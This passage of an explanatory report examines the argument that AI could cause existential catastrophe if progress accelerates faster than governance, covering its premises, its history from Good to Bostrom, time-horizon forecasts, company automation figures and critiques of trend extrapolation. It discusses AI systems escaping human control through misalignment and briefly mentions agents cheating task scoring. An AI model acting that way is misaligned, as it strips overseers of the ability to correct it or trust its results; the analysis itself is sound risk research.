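# Existential risk from AI if progress accelerates and governance does not keep up: the argument from current trends and the objections to it

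## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

If artificial intelligence (AI) improves much faster than expected, and no government, agreement or company rule can slow it, the result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time mainly futurists and science-fiction writers discussed it. Some people at the companies that build the most capable systems now defend it. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a viral post that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*).

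The claim is conditional, and people disagree separately about whether the condition will be met and whether disaster would follow. Someone can believe that runaway progress is very unlikely but would probably end in disaster.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors were able to rebuild. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might qualify, even if it killed no one.

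*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. If this process keeps accelerating progress, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. But each generation might be harder to build than the last, in which case the process would gradually stop. A *rapid takeoff* is a period, whatever its cause, in which AI makes years of progress at the earlier pace within months or less.

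The *no-governance condition* is the assumption that no law, agreement or company rule can slow or stop development when danger signs appear. A country with a long AI statute would still meet the condition if the statute could not slow or stop a dangerous project in time.

Recursive self-improvement is the most confusing of these terms. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. The group soon found that it had to agree on what the term meant. If it includes AI speeding up some steps while people do the rest, it seems to be happening already. If people only supply hardware and approve each proposal, their approval may become a formality, because they may no longer understand what they are approving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves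 the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that such a system does not yet exist and is not inevitable. The argument for existential risk requires research to speed up a great deal and the people checking it to fall behind, which could happen without full autonomy.

### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI capabilities keep rising at or above their present rate.
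2. AI automates AI research, which speeds progress further.
3. Nobody slows development when danger signs appear.
4. Systems built this way escape human control, or give a few people unchecked power.
5. The damage is permanent.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply rapid takeoff, and premise 3 is the no-governance condition. The conditional claim assumes all three, so its truth depends on premises 4 and 5. Measurements of how fast AI is improving bear mostly on premise 1 and partly on premise 2, so a reader could accept every trend line and still doubt that the systems would escape anyone's control. A critic who shows that the trend lines are unreliable gives a reason to lower estimates of the overall risk, but doesn't weaken the conditional claim.

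Premise 4 covers two disasters, loss of control and a seizure of power by a small group. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. It is usually explained by *misalignment*, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A small group could seize power without any misalignment, and an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would be more useful to them for this than one that sometimes disobeyed.

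MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat these two dangers separately and add others, including new weapons such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms. They reject the view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. They expect the same acceleration to bring longer healthy lives and great material abundance, but think speed is dangerous because people will face hard-to-reverse decisions faster than they can think them through. New weapons could cause a catastrophe even if premise 4 is false, so the five-premise argument does not cover every way very fast progress could go wrong.

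### From Good to Bostrom

The core of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

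Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His reasoning shows that the machine could improve on human designs, but not how long each round of improvement would take or that the next improvement would be as easy to find as the last. Good also thought such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

Good was hopeful at the time. He opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. In its most famous sentence, he calls the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit that condition. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should read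 "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by the machines.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had already expressed that pessimism about competition. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, adopted Good's idea of a runaway increase in machine intelligence and added an early form of the no-governance condition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Progress would continue, he thought, even if every government were terrified of it. He also added a date, relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware to predict greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Physical extinction was one possible outcome, and in his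 view perhaps not the most frightening one. If the prediction was wrong, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, supplied what Good's argument lacked, a way of thinking about how long the process would take. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the central equation:

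*Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of it. Suppose that after crossover the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. The speed of growth therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises, an empirical question that Good's reasoning left open.

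Bostrom thought a quick transition was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one, because he expected optimization power to rise sharply and recalcitrance probably to fall. The reading-group guide disputes the step that carries a project to crossover, using Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. So a product can help its makers and still be very far from driving its own development. AI that writes code and runs experiments for AI researchers contributes a much larger share of the work than a search engine does, but how much larger has to be measured.

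### How fast is "rapid"?

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of takeoff by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across virtually all intellectual work. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Current authors rarely mean a takeoff lasting minutes. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the 2025 scenario of that name, considers a vast improvement in AI over months to years. It focuses on software because developers can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes rapid takeoff as years of progress compressed into months or weeks,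 and notes that this spans Bostrom's "fast" and "moderate" categories. So the objection that no machine could become superintelligent overnight counts against Bostrom's fast takeoff but not against most current versions of the argument.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, defines it as a rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI systems can build more capable successors. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, quoted by the Future of Life Institute in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, used the phrase for a feedback loop that makes technological progress in general more than ten times faster in under five years. A respondent could reject that claim about all technology and still expect AI itself to improve very quickly.

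### Inside the laboratory and outside it

How fast AI systems gain capabilities is a separate question from how fast those capabilities change the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when widely available products use it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A forecaster who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and another who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could therefore both be right.

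History is not a clear guide to the gap between the two. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around a new power source.

Some definitions of takeoff use economic growth rather than progress in the laboratory. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, and the word "slow" has misled many readers. Christiano means that the change would be continuous, with weaker systems visibly transforming the world before stronger ones arrived.

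If Christiano is right, governments and the public would get warnings. The harder case is rapid progress inside a few laboratories that spreads slowly outside them. Outsiders judge AI by the products they can use, the test scores companies publish and economic statistics, all of which lag behind a system that exists only inside a company. Companies hold the evidence that would reveal an acceleration early, such as records of how much research AI is doing and how much faster the work is going. If a developer made three years' worth of progress between January and May, a regulator who receives a report each December would learn of it seven months after it was over.

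In a passage that Conitzer quotes, Anthropic expects something like this divergence even if recursive self-improvement succeeds. Learning a drug's long-term effects, waiting for the next election and building a long friendship would take as long as they do now. Most people would therefore feel change at the speed of those bottlenecks, while the laboratory ran "at the speed of compute". Ordinary life might seem normal just when intervention mattered most. This gives premise 3 some support without assuming greed or negligence, since governments cannot respond to danger signs they do not see.

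### Conditional and overall risk

A *conditional probability* is the probability of an outcome given certain assumptions. Suppose, with numbers invented to show the arithmetic, that rapid takeoff has a 30% chance of happening, that there is a 50% chance of no effective governance if it does, and that there is a 40% chance of existential catastrophe if both conditions hold. The conditional risk is 40%, and this scenario contributes 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, to the overall risk.

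The overall risk also includes every other route to catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% after a rapid takeoff under effective governance and 2% without a rapid takeoff.

| Route | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid takeoff, no effective governance | 30% × 50% × 40% | 6.0 points |
| Rapid takeoff, effective governance | 30% × 50% × 10% | 1.5 points |
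| No rapid takeoff | 70% × 2% | 1.4 points |
| Overall risk | | 8.9% |

A headline that reported "40% risk of catastrophe" and another that reported "9%" could both come from this table.

Each figure has to be conditional on the ones before it. A person might put the chance of ineffective governance at 20% in general but at 50% after a rapid takeoff, because legislators would have less time. Using the 20% figure here would reduce the first route from 6 points to 2.4. Small disagreements also compound. A sceptic who halves each of the three original figures arrives at 0.75 points, an eighth of the original 6.

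### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a probability to a stated event, usually with a date, and later events can show whether the forecaster was well calibrated. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, and its author need not think it likely. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable as a whole. For example, if a scenario has ten turning points, and we suppose each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the full scenario has about an 11% chance of coming true.

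Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to identify futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, just as military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable one is. They also favour conditional questions, which ask how likely an event is if a particular policy is adopted, because an official who knows only that the event has a 20% chance can't tell whether the policy would change that chance.

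In practice the two forms mix. Anthropic presents several scenarios, including one in which progress stalls, but calls the stall unlikely, which is a rough forecast. AI 2027 combines a dated story that branches into two endings with separate quantitative forecasts. A wrong date in such a story counts against the forecast of that date, but it weakens the broader argument only to the extent that one of the five premises depended on it.

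## How do researchers turn present trends into forecasts?

Most AI forecasts that give dates extend a quantity that has grown steadily for several years. Forecasters commonly use the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, combined scores on many tests, the computing power and cost of the systems, and the share of AI research done by AI. Extending these trends gives rough dates for the first two premises, continued progress and automated AI research.

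### Task length

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do without human help. In 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR had noticed that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) often had the knowledge for each step but failed to string many steps together. How long human experts needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

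METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can score. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. One way to write the curve is

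*p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon works out at *h* ÷ 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 0.7, about a seventh.

A two-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people around two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The success rate is an average, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a contractor on the first day, and a regular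 employee would often be quicker. A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can count as one long task.

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated its estimates. The first four rows below come from that recalculation, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

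| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

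The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR has few tasks hard enough to challenge the newest models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Stronger models have come out since. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

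The doubling time, which is the time the horizon takes to double, depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

| Start of trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR kept its old estimates for models before 2023, so the two figures in the top row share much of their data. The other rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. The new set of tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

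Other analysts have found the rate of growth more stable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), repeats the calculation while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a different machine-learning benchmark, using a language model to estimate how long people would need. Its doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) is close to METR's figure since 2023, but its estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate.

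### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait for any chosen task length is

*time to target = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)*

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Going from one hour to eight takes three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

A simple forecast estimates when AI will be able to complete a one-month task, meaning 160 hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.6 is a convenient starting point because its 12-hour time horizon is below the level at which METR considers its tasks unreliable. The target is 13.3 times as long, or 3.74 doublings away. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it reaches 160 hours 333 days after February 2026, in January 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, it takes 733 days and gets there in February 2028. METR's data support both doubling times, although the resulting dates are 13 months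 apart.

The starting horizon is uncertain too. Using the ends of its confidence interval spreads the dates further.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Date at 89 days per doubling | Date at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | April 2027 | September 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | May 2026 | October 2026 |

Both dates in the bottom row have already passed. A test set with no task longer than 30 hours could not have shown whether a model had reached the target.

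An error of a factor of two in the present horizon, or in the target, moves the forecast date by only one doubling time, while an error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. So forecasters who disagree by years about when AI will reach a distant target usually disagree about the growth rate, and settling whether today's horizon is 12 hours or 20 would not bring their dates much closer.

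These dates are for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a colleague on a month-long project. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, reaching one month at 80% takes two more doublings, which adds about six months at the faster rate and 13 at the slower. The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) disputes this assumption after finding that AI went from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

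On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours. Cotra warned against taking that estimate literally, but by early March considered the forecast much too conservative. According to Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research*, Cotra later thought 100 hours was a reasonable expectation for the end of 2026. To grow from 12 hours to 100 by then, the horizon would have to double about every 108 days, a rate between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

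### Combined scores, computing power and cost

Any single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model together. Researchers can then compare an old model that took mostly easy tests with a new one that took mostly hard ones, provided that enough other models have results that connect the two sets of tests.

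In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a score of 174 does not indicate twice the capability of a score of 87.

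Extending the line by a year gives an index score of 188 in November 2027, but nobody knows what score a system would need to do AI research by itself. Some forecasters therefore convert the scores into METR horizons, which are easier to interpret. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the converted horizons, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own research tasks.

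To compare high scores with ordinary office work, Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks of its own. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, because computers can check the answers automatically. A fourth measure, on which models had no external tools, did not show the same speed-up, but it had too little early data to settle the matter. Much AI research consists of writing and running code, so a speed-up limited to programming could still matter a great deal for premise 2.

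Other forecasters project the inputs to AI, such as computing power. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Computing power is easier to project than capability, because companies plan chip orders and data centres years ahead. But to forecast capability from computing power, forecasters must also assume how much each increase improves a model's abilities. Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same chips, so a slowdown in chip supply would not necessarily slow progress in capabilities by the same amount.

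The cost of AI is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the 13-fold annual rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months. Cost matters to the argument about rapid takeoff because it limits how many copies of a capable system a company can afford to run.

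### The share of AI research that AI does

Benchmarks measure AI research only indirectly. Some companies have begun to publish figures on the work itself, though each company counts something different.

Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The figure does not cover research or show how much human work AI replaced. AI's share would reach 80%, for example, if engineers wrote as much code as before and AI added four lines for each of theirs.

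A second Anthropic figure is closer to what premise 2 requires. The share of the company's research and development (R&D) that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the direction of that work, and they did or closely supervised the other 74%.

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the research tasks staff delegate to them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents succeeded without help at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Staff choose what to delegate, so the percentage would change if they delegated harder work, even if the agents stayed the same. It also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An AI could succeed at 46% of the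 tasks it receives while doing a tenth of the research or two thirds of it, so OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% do not show which company has automated more.

Shares are also hard to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100%. Anthropic's second figure grew 26-fold in five months, doubling about once a month. At that rate, it would reach 100% in October 2026. Yet in observations from late September, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. METR still rated the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. An S-shaped curve, which flattens as it nears 100%, suits a share better. Drawn through the same two points, it passes 90% around January 2027. But two points are not enough to determine where the curve will flatten, and the work that people keep longest may be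 the hardest for AI.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on September 28, 2026, uses trends like these to argue that a rapid takeoff is possible. The paper comes from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

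The argument starts with how much of the work AI already does, citing both Anthropic figures and evidence from two other companies. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed R&D tasks that would take staff days. Google reported that AI had a part in nearly all its work on code, technical designs and research ideas, according to a Chinese-language article by Dong (2026), *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First Paper on Recursive Self-Improvement*. However, a company that runs very many agents can routinely complete days-long tasks and still fail at most of those it attempts. A month later, OpenAI's agents were failing at just over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

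On this view, the most important ability for AI is pursuing one research goal through dozens of connected steps over hours or days. A researcher proposes a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment, analyses the result, works out what went wrong and changes course. An AI that could do all of this in sequence would start the feedback loop. Dong adds that AI research is unusually easy to automate because almost all of it happens on computers. Code runs at once and many results come back quickly, whereas a chemist or a manufacturer has to wait for physical processes.

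Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Training a top researcher takes many years, but a company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. By one estimate, if AI matched top human researchers and cost about as much to run as today's leading models, a single leading company's existing computers could support the equivalent of millions of such researchers. An improvement to the underlying model would reach every copy at once.

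How much automated AI researchers would speed up progress depends, as with Bostrom's recalcitrance, on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The paper expresses this through the returns to research effort, *r*. Each improvement in AI researchers helps produce the next, and these rounds speed up when *r* is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1. The paper cites studies of past progress in three areas of AI research, with central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. It calculates that if AI research became fully automated and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This figure depends on both full automation and sustained returns, and growth models of self-improvement differ on whether returns would stay in that range.

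In Stan's paraphrase of the paper, "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI could automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. For a three-month task of 480 hours, again starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the formula above gives May 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days and December 2028 if it is 196 days. Mid-2028 is towards the later end of that range, so the forecast doesn't require the fastest trend to continue. It still assumes that progress on benchmark tasks carries over to research projects, which are less tidy and can rarely be scored automatically.

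The researchers who warn of an intelligence explosion call it far from certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles they name: too little computing power, parts of research that resist automation, diminishing returns, and training runs that take a long time regardless of the number of researchers. In the summary published by the research organisation GovAI, they say that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome these obstacles. They have shown that a large acceleration is consistent with the data but have not estimated its probability.

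They expect great benefits, including medical cures years earlier, and three main dangers. Change could come faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI, and a small lead in AI could become a decisive one that weakens the checks on those who hold it. In the worst case, they write, a loss of control could end in human extinction. They therefore ask governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI is doing, and prepare ways to slow or stop dangerous work, warning that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins.

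### Dates from inside the laboratories

In *Automating AI Research*, written earlier in 2026, Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that a small model, well behind the leading ones, might train its successor within a year or two.

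He based this mainly on public evidence. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times. AI systems did less well at improving small language models through further training. The best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by human experts.

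Clark argues that AI research advances mostly by making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with only an occasional transforming idea. AI is already good at that kind of engineering, so he thinks it could advance the field without much originality, though more slowly. He thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, and saw its early successes in mathematics as weak evidence that it might. That evidence has since become much stronger. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by the LessWrong author djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. These results support Clark's forecast, but they do not settle how well AI would choose what to study, because the promise of a research direction cannot be checked the way a proof can.

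In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting the first deadline makes the second somewhat more believable, although OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern. A target comes with no probability attached, and a company may choose an ambitious one to motivate staff or attract investors. An automated researcher might also still work under human direction, which would fall short of what Clark forecasts.

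The British government's AI Security Institute has drawn a more cautious conclusion than the companies, based on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it considers it plausible that the trend will lead in the coming years to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, but it gives no year.

The forecasts of March 2028, mid-2028 and the end of 2028 roughly agree, but they are not independent. Clark and the chief scientist of the company that set the March target both helped write the September paper. All three forecasts also draw on much the same benchmarks and company records, so an error in those would shift all the dates together.

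## How far can the trend lines be trusted?

The forecasts that point to 2028 extend curves that researchers have measured over only a few years, mostly on tests. Because nothing grows exponentially for ever, many critics expect AI progress to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but then slows and levels off.

### Exponential or S-curve?

The standard S-curve is the logistic, and each logistic has an exponential that it resembles early on:

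*logistic = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))*

*exponential = L × e^(k(t − m))*

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *m* is the date at which the logistic reaches half its ceiling. Dividing the logistic by the exponential shows that the percentage by which the logistic is lower equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% lower.

No current measurement of AI could detect a gap that small. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) puts the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. The logistic and exponential curves don't differ by that much until the logistic reaches half its ceiling, and getting there from a tenth of the ceiling takes 3.2 doublings of the exponential. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that is about 14 months, so growth could be little more than a year from its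 turning point and still look exponential.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Their curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, which would mean the slowdown had already begun. But they minimised errors in the raw horizons, whereas METR uses their logarithms. With raw horizons, the few longest ones largely determine the shape of the curve.

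Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, the horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from later training in step-by-step reasoning, and each follows an S-curve. Growth from a series of such technologies can look exponential while new ones keep arriving, but it stops when they don't. This model's forecasts were about the same as those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened. They present the model as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue.

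The simple S-curve failed almost at once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that the next model released landed well above it, and compares this to official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting that growth was about to level off. The two-part model has lasted longer, but its plateau was not visible in Epoch AI's combined index, where the record was still rising in November 2026. METR objects to S-curves because, without data from the flattening part, small changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

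That objection doesn't establish that growth is exponential. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's newer data: a plain exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. For the three that keep growing, the average date for reaching a one-month horizon ranged from November 2027 to September 2028. The range was wider for a 125-year horizon, from December 2029 to July 2032. The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon. When a commenter suggested that METR's older data would separate the curves, Moss added those data and found little change.

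Scores on single benchmarks often follow S-curves. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that logistic curves best fit the top scores on two well-known tests, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, with ceilings of 94% and 92%. But no model can score above 100%, so these curves had to flatten however good the models became. On a third test, the best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible and shows that seven or eight data points are too few to settle much.

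### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs have neither, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR should have given the most prominence to its results on the tasks that best represent real engineering work. Training may widen the gap between benchmark results and performance on real jobs, because developers can train a model on any task that a computer can grade, so models get the most practice at the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

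The best reply is that the messiness of real-world tasks may delay the trend without stopping it. METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, starting from different levels. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If they also double every 131 days, computer use is about two years behind software.

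Studies of working programmers test the point more directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

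Other things at the company had also changed, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. This gave a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and AI may have caused some, all or none of it. Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

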